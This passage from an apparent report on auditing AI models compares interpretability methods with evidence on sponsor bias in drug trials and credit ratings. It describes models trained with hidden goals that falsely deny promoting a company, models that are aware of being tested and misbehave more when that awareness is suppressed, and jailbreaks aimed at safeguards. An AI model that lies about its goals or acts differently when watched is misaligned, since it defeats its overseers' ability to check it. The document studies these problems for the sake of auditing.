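Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on trained lies with larger probes and a training set of about 163,000 transcripts. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the study by Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last. The improvement seems real, because the better of the two probes in the earlier study had an AUROC of only 0.75 on the trained lies. The two studies' headline figures aren't directly comparable, though, because balanced accuracy depends on where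 the researchers set the threshold and AUROC doesn't.

However, activations were not always necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908. Even if a model always answers that it was truthful, it may give that answer a slightly lower probability when it is lying. An auditor with grey-box access could see that difference in probability.

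With either method, the auditor still has to find the right situation to test. One model in the study promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials when the model was told that it was talking to a business customer, but flagged 2% of similar denials when it was told that the user was on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense believes its denial in the free-tier setting, where it behaves normally. An auditor who happened to question it in that setting would conclude that it was honest, even with full access to its activations.

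### Which questions need internals

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to establish.

| Audit question | Access that seems necessary |
|---|---|
| Do a model's decisions differ between groups on average? | Black-box, with many queries |
| Does a language model have a bad habit that shows up in its replies? | Black-box, preferably with control over the chat format |
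| Did fine-tuning plant biased text? | Grey-box, for the models before and after |
| Is a model's denial a lie? | At least grey-box |
| Did the developer pass off one answer as another? | White-box |
| Does unwritten awareness of a test change behaviour? | White-box, with the power to steer |
| Where did a behaviour come from? | Training data |

An independent auditor can answer the question about groups with little help from the developer. Arguably an auditor should be the one to answer it, because internal access would add almost nothing and the developer would still have a conflict of interest. The developer's advantage is greatest in tracing a behaviour to its source, as Anthropic did with the replies in Russian.

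The evidence doesn't show that every audit needs white-box access to be useful for finding unknown faults. An auditor with a limited budget might do better to ask for raw text sampling, output probabilities and an earlier version of the model before asking for activations. Those three also reveal less about how the model works than activations do, so a developer may be more willing to provide them.

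Anthropic reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave more. An auditor cannot confirm by prompting the model that the researchers suppressed what they meant to. Even an auditor who never uses a sparse autoencoder to look for faults may therefore need one to check what a developer says it found with its own.

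## Whether outsiders can check a developer's result

The three positions also differ on whether readers can take an interpretability result on the word of whoever produced it. Results depend a lot on the analyst's choices, and standard methods sometimes find convincing patterns in models that have learned nothing. A developer's conflict of interest therefore matters more than it would if everyone with access to the model got the same answer.

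### The analyst's choices

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their choices in unusual detail. They wanted a probe that could detect harmful requests, even when they came with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They had to choose which layer of the model to read, whether to read one fixed token or take the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which requests to train on, and which jailbreaks to hold back for the final test.

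The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets with different formatting (some prompts ended in brackets, for instance), so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the formatting. This could easily have misled the team, but they noticed the problem and cleaned the data.

Someone also has to set the threshold at which a probe flags a reply, name each feature and pick the examples to publish. A feature that responds to angry letters could be named "anger", "complaints" or "formal correspondence", and a reader who saw only two examples might accept any of these names.

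Trying many versions of a test isn't dishonest, but it makes lucky results more likely. Suppose a team probes a model for a property the model doesn't represent, using five layers and four token positions, for 20 tests in total. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that publishes only its best result would therefore usually have a false finding to report.

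Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so real tests overlap and the chance of any false finding is lower than 64% for the same number of tests. But a real project can easily involve more than 20 combinations. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the limit for each is 0.25%, and the chance of any false finding falls to about 5%. This works only if the team counts every test it ran, including those it abandoned.

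### Findings in models that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat interpretability findings as statistical estimates, state how uncertain they are, and compare them with what the same method finds in a model that can't have the property in question. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis had run many tests without correcting for their number.

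One of its experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of the trained model and of 100 copies with random weights. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing but was not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. Words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, and a random network's activations probably retain enough information about the words for a probe to use.

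Comparing a trained model with randomised copies takes little arithmetic. The researcher counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained model, adds one, and divides by the total number of copies plus one. If none of 20 copies scores as well, the result is 1/21, or 4.8%, just under the usual 5% limit. One finding that passed came from probes that estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. The representations of the words alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, but the trained model's final layers still did clearly better than randomised ones.

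Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to predict which words would activate the feature. For the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate on the random versions as on the trained one, although the gap was wider for small models.

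A network with random weights still reacts differently to different words, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. An easily described feature may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found a measure that distinguished trained models from random ones. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

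In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held part of an autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. It scored 0.87 for how well people or models could interpret its features, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model.

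They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common features. If autoencoders for language models also miss rare features, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. That supports Anthropic's decision not to conclude much from its autoencoder's failure to show a feature for graders in Mythos Preview.

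### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a perfect experiment can support more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits (parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own). Each circuit had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps.

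They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for each in the network. Both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. These were causal tests that changed the network's internal states, so the problem is more than mistaking correlation for cause.

Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks had fewer. All the networks were tiny compared with language models, so the ambiguity may be less severe in a frontier model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale should show why.

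*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example. A model copies its input to two places, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. One team deletes B, sees that the model still works, and concludes that A alone produces the answer. Another team deletes A and concludes the same about B. Each team would get the same result however often it repeated its own experiment. Showing that both are wrong takes a different experiment, such as forcing on either A or B while the input is off. The model answers yes in both cases, so neither place can be the only one that produces the answer.

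An engineer who wants to predict or control a behaviour may be happy with any explanation that works, but a safety claim often needs the correct one. For example, an outsider who exactly repeated Anthropic's suppression experiment on Mythos Preview would probably see the same rise in misuse, but still not know whether the steering had weakened the model's awareness of being tested or its suspicion of the user.

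### Results on practical tasks

A method that reveals what a model represents should help with a task that people care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders do this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the best of several ordinary probing methods, then checked whether adding probes built on autoencoder features to the options improved the result. An autoencoder probe was picked on 14 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average score. They also didn't help when training examples were scarce or unevenly split between classes.

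How the researchers chose the winning method matters as much as the result. They picked each method on one set of data and scored it on another. They write that they could have fooled themselves into thinking autoencoders were better if they had trained probes on many autoencoders and kept whichever scored best on the final test.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result with harmful requests. An ordinary probe detected them almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the team spot the formatting problem in its data. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

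DeepMind's team published negative results about sparse autoencoders after putting a lot of work into them, then moved most of its effort elsewhere. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the team's leader, describes a broader turn towards work that researchers can test on concrete tasks. Publishing the negative results is good evidence that a developer will report findings that count against its own work. It is weaker evidence that a developer would report findings that would delay a product, since the team was criticising a research tool.

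Researchers still disagree about sparse autoencoders. A June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool", and Smith and colleagues never said they were useless. But readers of a system card should probably give more weight to an autoencoder result if the developer also reports how a simple probe did on the same question.

### Reanalysis, reruns and repeats

Outsiders can check a published finding in several ways, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them replication.

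| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing the developer's data | The recorded data, and preferably the code | The calculation is correct and survives other reasonable choices | Whether the data were suitable or complete |
| Rerunning the experiment on the same model | White-box access | The result holds for that model on fresh data | Whether another explanation fits equally well |
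| Repeating the method on an open-weight model | A full description, and preferably the code | The method works beyond the developer's own model | Whether the claim about the closed model is true |

Reanalysis takes fewer resources than other checks and can be very effective. Cooney and colleagues used it to find a threshold error in a well-known lie detector. It can also show how much a result depends on the analyst. In one neuroscience study that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites, different research groups used the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results.

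Outsiders can directly confirm a claim about a model only by rerunning the experiment on that model, and they need to be sure it is the same model. They have rarely been able to do this with closed models, so they have mostly repeated the methods on open ones.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to show the steps by which a model reaches an answer. The researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using features that people can name. They then draw a graph for a single prompt, showing how these features influenced each other and the answer. Anthropic used these graphs in ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a frontier model, and reported that the model planned ahead and reasoned in several steps.

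Haiku's weights are closed, so outsiders couldn't rerun those experiments. But in May 2025 Anthropic released code for making the graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported that many of the original findings had been reproduced on several small models. For example, when Google's Gemma-2-2B completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas became active before features for saying "Austin". The graph also showed direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

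Some of these repeats were more independent than others. Lindsey and Ameisen had worked on the original research, and members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led work on the shared code. An error in that code could affect everyone who used it. EleutherAI, a research non-profit, and the company Goodfire wrote their own versions, so their results are a better check.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is especially useful because earlier researchers had already partly explained the mechanism it studies. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the old model GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. The earlier work had found neurons that promoted years later than the starting year, whatever that year was. Goodfire also found features that promoted large numbers, but some of the most influential ones depended little on the starting year.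 One could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature tracked whether numbers were odd or even, which doesn't help with this task.

Goodfire thinks the method may break up the computation differently than earlier researchers did. It also discloses that it hand-picked the features it shows for their clear or interesting meanings. Without the earlier work, a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the graph was an incomplete guide to the mechanism.

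Lindsey and colleagues report a similar mismatch for addition. Other research suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but the graphs show what looks like a lookup table. Each graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general. The imitation often leaves out so much that nobody can trace the important steps.

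All this is fairly strong evidence that circuit tracing finds real structure in models and sometimes distorts what it finds. It makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more believable in general but can't confirm any particular claim about Haiku. A failure on a small open model would also have been hard to interpret, since the small model might lack the ability in question.

### Different answers for different users

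Two careful measurements of the same model can also differ because the model responds to who is asking. In the August 2026 Transluce study mentioned earlier, *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. There were 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and invented members of the public. The researchers put each user's email address, name and job where Claude Code would normally store them.

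Compared with members of the public, the well-known AI figures lowered Claude Sonnet 5's confidence that it would act as it had said by 1.4 percentage points on average, and its estimate of its chance of solving hard problems by 1.5 points. An earlier version, Sonnet 4.6, marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Invented staff at the same organisations caused smaller shifts in the same direction.

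Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with an ordinary user, and the difference was significant for 16 after correcting for the number of tests. The study found no evidence that she or anyone else had sought such treatment.

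If a developer's employee and an outsider run the same test from their own accounts, their results could therefore differ by a point or two even if neither made a mistake. The model's written reasoning would rarely reveal the cause, since in the main experiment it mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of the responses that the researchers checked.

Zhong and colleagues disclose that they tried more tasks in a pilot and expanded the ones that showed an effect, and that they chose Claude versions that had shown some of the largest effects, so the typical effect is probably smaller than the published one. When they repeated the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the main shifts went the same way, but different people caused the largest ones, and Askell dropped to 45th. Most of the tasks also asked the model to predict or judge something, so they are weaker evidence of how it would act.

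Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objected that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. For a straightforward comparison of two results, though, both parties can easily run the test under the same set of identities and publish which ones they used.

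### Whether independence is enough

An auditor with no stake in the result who tries 20 tests and reports the best has the same 64% chance of a false finding as a developer who does so. Independence also doesn't stop a probe from picking up brackets or make two explanations easier to tell apart. A neutral analyst is less likely to prefer the reassuring answer, but that helps only with errors caused by that preference.

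Repeating the test on fresh data gives more protection against lucky results. Suppose a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, and then repeats the best one on fresh data. If there is nothing to find, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%, and the chance that the repeat then passes too is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. That chance is the same whether the developer or an outsider runs the second test. The fresh data need to come from a different source, because a probe that had learned to detect brackets instead of the intended concept would pass again on data with the same formatting.

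It also helps when researchers preregister their work, filing a plan before they see the results, as drug researchers do. A team can still explore freely and then register a test of whatever it finds. Shared code lets outsiders catch mistakes that no plan would prevent, and the tools for this are improving. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring the internals of open models, lists an early version of a tool for replicating interpretability papers and a benchmark with 16,000 known features.

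*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state which other explanations they have failed to rule out. Its comparisons with randomised models don't require training a new frontier model, and some take no more compute than running the existing model once. Developers could include these comparisons in their system cards without giving any auditor access.

Independence matters most when a repeated test fails. A developer that runs its own second test can drop the failed result, move on to its next-best one and keep testing until one passes, and readers will see only the pass. An outsider prevents this by holding the test plan, supplying the fresh data and agreeing beforehand to publish either way, even if the developer's staff do all the work on the model.

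## What clinical trials show about sponsors and results

Drug companies test their own products, and universities and governments often test the same ones, so medical researchers have been able to measure how much findings depend on who produces them. No one has good measurements of this yet for interpretability.

The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

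If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favour the product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would (50 × 1.27 = 63.5). If the funding causes the whole difference, 14 of those 64 favourable results are due to the sponsor, and the other 50 would have appeared anyway. Sponsored studies are therefore still worth reading, but with some scepticism.

Lundh and colleagues also looked at standard measures of study quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they did better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who graded each study with the usual checklist would therefore have missed the bias. An auditor who checks only that a developer carried out its published interpretability analysis competently could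 miss bias in the same way.

### Newer estimates

Many of the comparisons behind the Cochrane figures are between studies that differed in more than their funding. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues reduced this problem in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023) by drawing on research that compares trials within the same meta-analysis (a study that pools trials of one treatment). They compared results using a ratio of odds ratios. A treatment that cuts the odds of a heart attack by 20%, for example, has an odds ratio of 0.80. The ratio of odds ratios is the odds ratio from commercially funded trials divided by the one from other trials, so it is below 1 if the commercial trials show a larger benefit.

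Across 2,725 trials, the pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no effect. But the pooled studies had assessed funding in two different ways. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that recorded only whether a company had paid, and 0.88, an exaggeration of 12%, in studies that assessed the risk of the funder influencing the trial. At that rate, a treatment with a true odds ratio of 0.80 would appear to have one of about 0.70.

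Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but they say it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, a company's control over a study matters more than its funding. That would weaken the case for in-house interpretability research, because a developer studying its own model controls the design, analysis and report.

A larger project by many of the same researchers has data on 4,936 trials. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report its preliminary ratio as 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. That figure uses only about a fifth of the data and is not the project's main analysis.

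Results also differ between fields. *The effect of journal impact factor, reporting conflicts, and reporting funding sources* found no evidence that funding affected results in trials of back pain treatments. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01 for cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of those trials had no industry funding, so the comparison was weak. Overall, the newer work suggests that sponsorship exaggerates benefits by around 10% or less on average, and by more where the sponsor is in control.

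### Whether the funder causes the difference

An association between funding and results doesn't prove that the funding influenced the results. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so companies have good reason to test only the drugs they expect to work.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

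Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same alternative without its maker's involvement. (The average advantage over the other drug or placebo was 0.35 standard deviations, and sponsorship added 0.17.) Oostrom also confirmed that companies tend to fund trials of better drugs and test them against weaker alternatives, so a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials mixes these choices with the effect of sponsorship itself.

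The effect was 39% in comparisons that included trials without a sponsor, and 83% in comparisons between trials with different industry funders. One would expect this if each company leans towards its own product. It is also an argument against asking AI companies to audit their rivals, since that would replace one bias with its opposite.

Sponsorship wasn't assigned at random, so the trials may have differed in ways that Oostrom couldn't observe. But the estimate hardly changed when she controlled for dose, length of trial, and patients' age, sex and severity of illness. This is fairly strong evidence that sponsorship changes the published results for antidepressants. There were too few antipsychotic trials to show a significant effect on their own.

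### Weak comparisons and favourable wording

A company can make its drug look good without falsifying anything by choosing a weak comparison. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, give the examples of testing a drug against a placebo when a proven treatment exists, or against a poor version of the rival treatment.

Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The results in the title are circular, so they can't all reflect a true ranking of the three drugs. They could come from chance or from how the companies designed and reported the trials. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at company-funded trials that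 compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another statin or a different kind of drug. It found that the odds of a significant result in favor of the test drug were about 20 times as high when that drug's maker had funded the trial. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the estimate is imprecise, but even 4 is a large effect, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

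The choice of patients can have the same effect. In 1996, researchers without a sponsor pooled earlier trials and concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort helped with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found the remedy ineffective for major depression. According to Oostrom, critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest advocates didn't expect it to help such patients.

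An interpretability team could similarly compare a new tool with a badly tuned probe, or look for signs of deception only in scenarios where the model has little reason to deceive.

Sponsors can also describe an ordinary result in flattering terms. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 industry-sponsored analyses with 25 others. (A network meta-analysis compares several treatments at once by combining trials that each tested only some of them.) Where the two groups could be compared, the size of the benefit did not differ importantly, but all 25 sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, against 20 of the others. Cochrane similarly found less agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies. Readers can guard against this by checking the numbers, if the report includes them. Anthropic's September system card gives no rates for its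 ten patterns, so its readers have only the wording to judge by.

### What the regulator saw and what journals published

The most harmful practices are hiding whole trials and changing which outcome counts as the main one. Readers normally can't see either, but both show up in the records of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get a drug approved, a company must register the trials it intends to rely on and specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must later report the results using those methods and give the FDA the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves.

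*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. The FDA classed a trial as positive if the drug succeeded on the main outcome the company had named in advance.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented it as positive | No article |
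|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA saw 74, of which 38 (51%) were positive. Eleven articles presented an unsuccessful trial as a success by highlighting another, favourable result as though it had been the main one. Nine of these articles omitted the planned main result.

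The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published record exaggerated the benefit by about a third. The drugs still did better than placebo in the full data. But the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% across drugs, so the journals were also a poor guide to which drug worked best. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that the journals were missing none of the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials in this dataset but 60% of the sertraline (Zoloft) trials.

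Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. This uncertainty matters less for AI, because a developer publishes its own system card and no journal can reject it.

The same group later examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The 11% uses a slightly different count from the one in the table. The exaggeration of the benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. As a share of the actual benefit, it fell less, from about a third to about a fifth, because the newer drugs also had a smaller benefit (0.24 standard deviations).

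The failures were confined to two of the four drugs. Of the seven vilazodone trials the FDA knew of, only the two successful ones appeared in journals. Two desvenlafaxine trials each failed on their main outcome and were published only in a joint article. It handled patients who had dropped out differently from the original plan, which made the combined result significant. The separate failures were not reported until the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was small and not significant.

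For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, they found no missing trials and no switched outcomes.

### What registration and disclosure achieved

Reformers hoped that public registration would stop researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

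Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a declared main outcome, researchers could have presented that benefit as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Still, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at about the same time. For instance, companies may have had fewer good heart drugs left to test. The registry also opened only in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding. Those trials could have been registered before anyone knew the results, but probably not before they were designed. Registration is a plausible cause of part of the fall, but it is hard to say how much.

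These trials were publicly funded, though companies often contributed money or drugs, and Kaplan and Irvin found no link between industry co-sponsorship and a positive result. If registration did cause the fall, researchers without a product to sell had also been picking their best outcomes, so independent interpretability auditors would need to register their plans too.

Separately, Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration. It was also smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones, though that difference was significant only at the 10% level. Both findings fit her argument that the effect comes mainly from unpublished trials. She estimates that including the missing trials would shrink the effect by 50% to 90%, but this rests on strong assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has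 seen.

Registering a trial makes its existence public but not its results, so a 2007 US law requires companies and universities to post the results of many trials. The government has hardly enforced it. In their 2022 update, Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion.

Access to data has lagged further behind. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials. The full protocol was available for 82% of them, but only 16 trials had already made their data available, and only three had shared both data and analysis code. Trials funded only by industry shared their protocols more often than the rest (92% against 72%) but almost never shared their data (one of 303 trials). AI developers may likewise find it easier to publish their study plans than to give outsiders their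 models' activations.

### Which position this supports

In medicine, companies still do research on the products they sell. Industry provided at least some of the money for 68% of the trials that Siena and colleagues examined and all of it for half of them. In 21%, only company staff analysed the data. But a drug company can't decide for itself that its evidence is good enough, because the regulator can inspect the data and refuse to approve the drug.

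This is closest to the third position, in which the developer investigates and outsiders check. But the FDA's check is much stronger than a typical AI audit. The FDA learns of a trial before anyone knows the result, so the company can't quietly drop the trial. It works from the raw data, not a summary. And if the company refuses to cooperate, it can't sell the drug. An embedded evaluator with good access might have the first two advantages, but not the third under a voluntary agreement.

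Journal readers have to rely on the results that sponsors choose to submit and editors choose to print. For the older antidepressants, the success rate of trials appeared to be 94% because of this selection, when it was actually 51%. This is strong evidence from medicine against leaving interpretability findings to developers alone.

Checking existing trials can't replace running independent ones. Oostrom could measure the effect of sponsorship only because other people had tested the same drugs. If outsiders never run their own studies of a model's internals, nobody will be able to tell how biased the developers' results are.

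The FDA's record also suggests that a thorough check by outside evaluators does little for the public if confidentiality agreements keep the results private. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials all along, but most doctors did not. For their 2008 study, Turner and his coauthors got the FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained paper copies through freedom of information requests. The FDA also approved vilazodone although five of the drug's seven trials had failed, because the agency's task was to decide whether there was enough evidence that the drug worked, not to correct the impression that readers got from journals.

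### Where the comparison breaks down

Depression trials have an agreed endpoint. In most of the trials Oostrom used, a psychiatrist or psychologist scored each patient on a standard scale, and a patient counted as responding if the score fell by at least half. Interpretability has no comparable standard. Anthropic alone has reported evaluation awareness by turn, by conversation and by transcript, with different definitions each time. The FDA can catch a company that switches outcomes because everyone can see the original outcome. Without a standard measure, a developer can choose a flattering one and not be accused of switching.

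Trials are also hard to hide completely because they take months or years and involve hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. An interpretability researcher can train a probe in an afternoon and delete an unwelcome result without anyone outside the company knowing. Interpretability has few registries, and registering every such experiment would be unreasonable. A more realistic rule would cover only the analyses that a developer intends to cite as evidence of safety, much as the FDA's rule covers only trials that support an application. The developer could still explore privately and register only the tests it expected to pass.

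Drugs stay the same for decades, so old trials remain useful. Doctors still prescribe Prozac, for example, which the FDA approved in 1987, so a trial of it from the 1990s is still relevant. Oostrom found that antidepressant trials took a median of four years to get from registration to publication. AI models change within months, so a finding about a frontier model that took that long would be of only historical interest, and any register or review for interpretability would have to work in weeks.

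A finding that a model hides its awareness of being tested is more like a drug's side effect than its benefit, and Cochrane found only four papers that compared side effects by sponsor. Their combined ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show a bias in either direction. The well-established results about benefits may therefore not apply to the kind of finding that matters most for AI safety.

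Sponsors don't always push results in the favourable direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in studies done before human trials, the average effect was more than twice as large in those without industry funding, although industry alone had funded only three of the 49 studies. A plausible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates a drug's effect, while an academic may gain a publication from a striking result.

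If that is right, a developer's interpretability work may be most reliable when it guides the developer's own decisions, such as whether to change the training, and least reliable when it appears in a document meant to reassure customers. An outside auditor would then learn more from the internal reports that the developer's engineers acted on than from the system card.

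## What credit ratings and other audits show about who pays

An auditor that no developer owns or governs may still depend on developers for its income. Credit rating agencies have been in a similar position for about 50 years. They are separate companies from the borrowers they rate, but the borrowers pay them, and economists have measured how this affects the ratings.

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Many pension funds and insurers can hold only bonds rated BBB or better, so a good rating lets a borrower pay less interest. Investors want accurate ratings, while the companies that issue bonds want high ones.

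Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they switched to charging issuers, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings with others who hadn't paid. Published interpretability findings have the same problem, because anyone can read them for free. That leaves developers, governments and donors as the likely funders.

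### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds for different customers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, because the study compares two ratings of the same bond.

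S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, as if it had moved one bond in five up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

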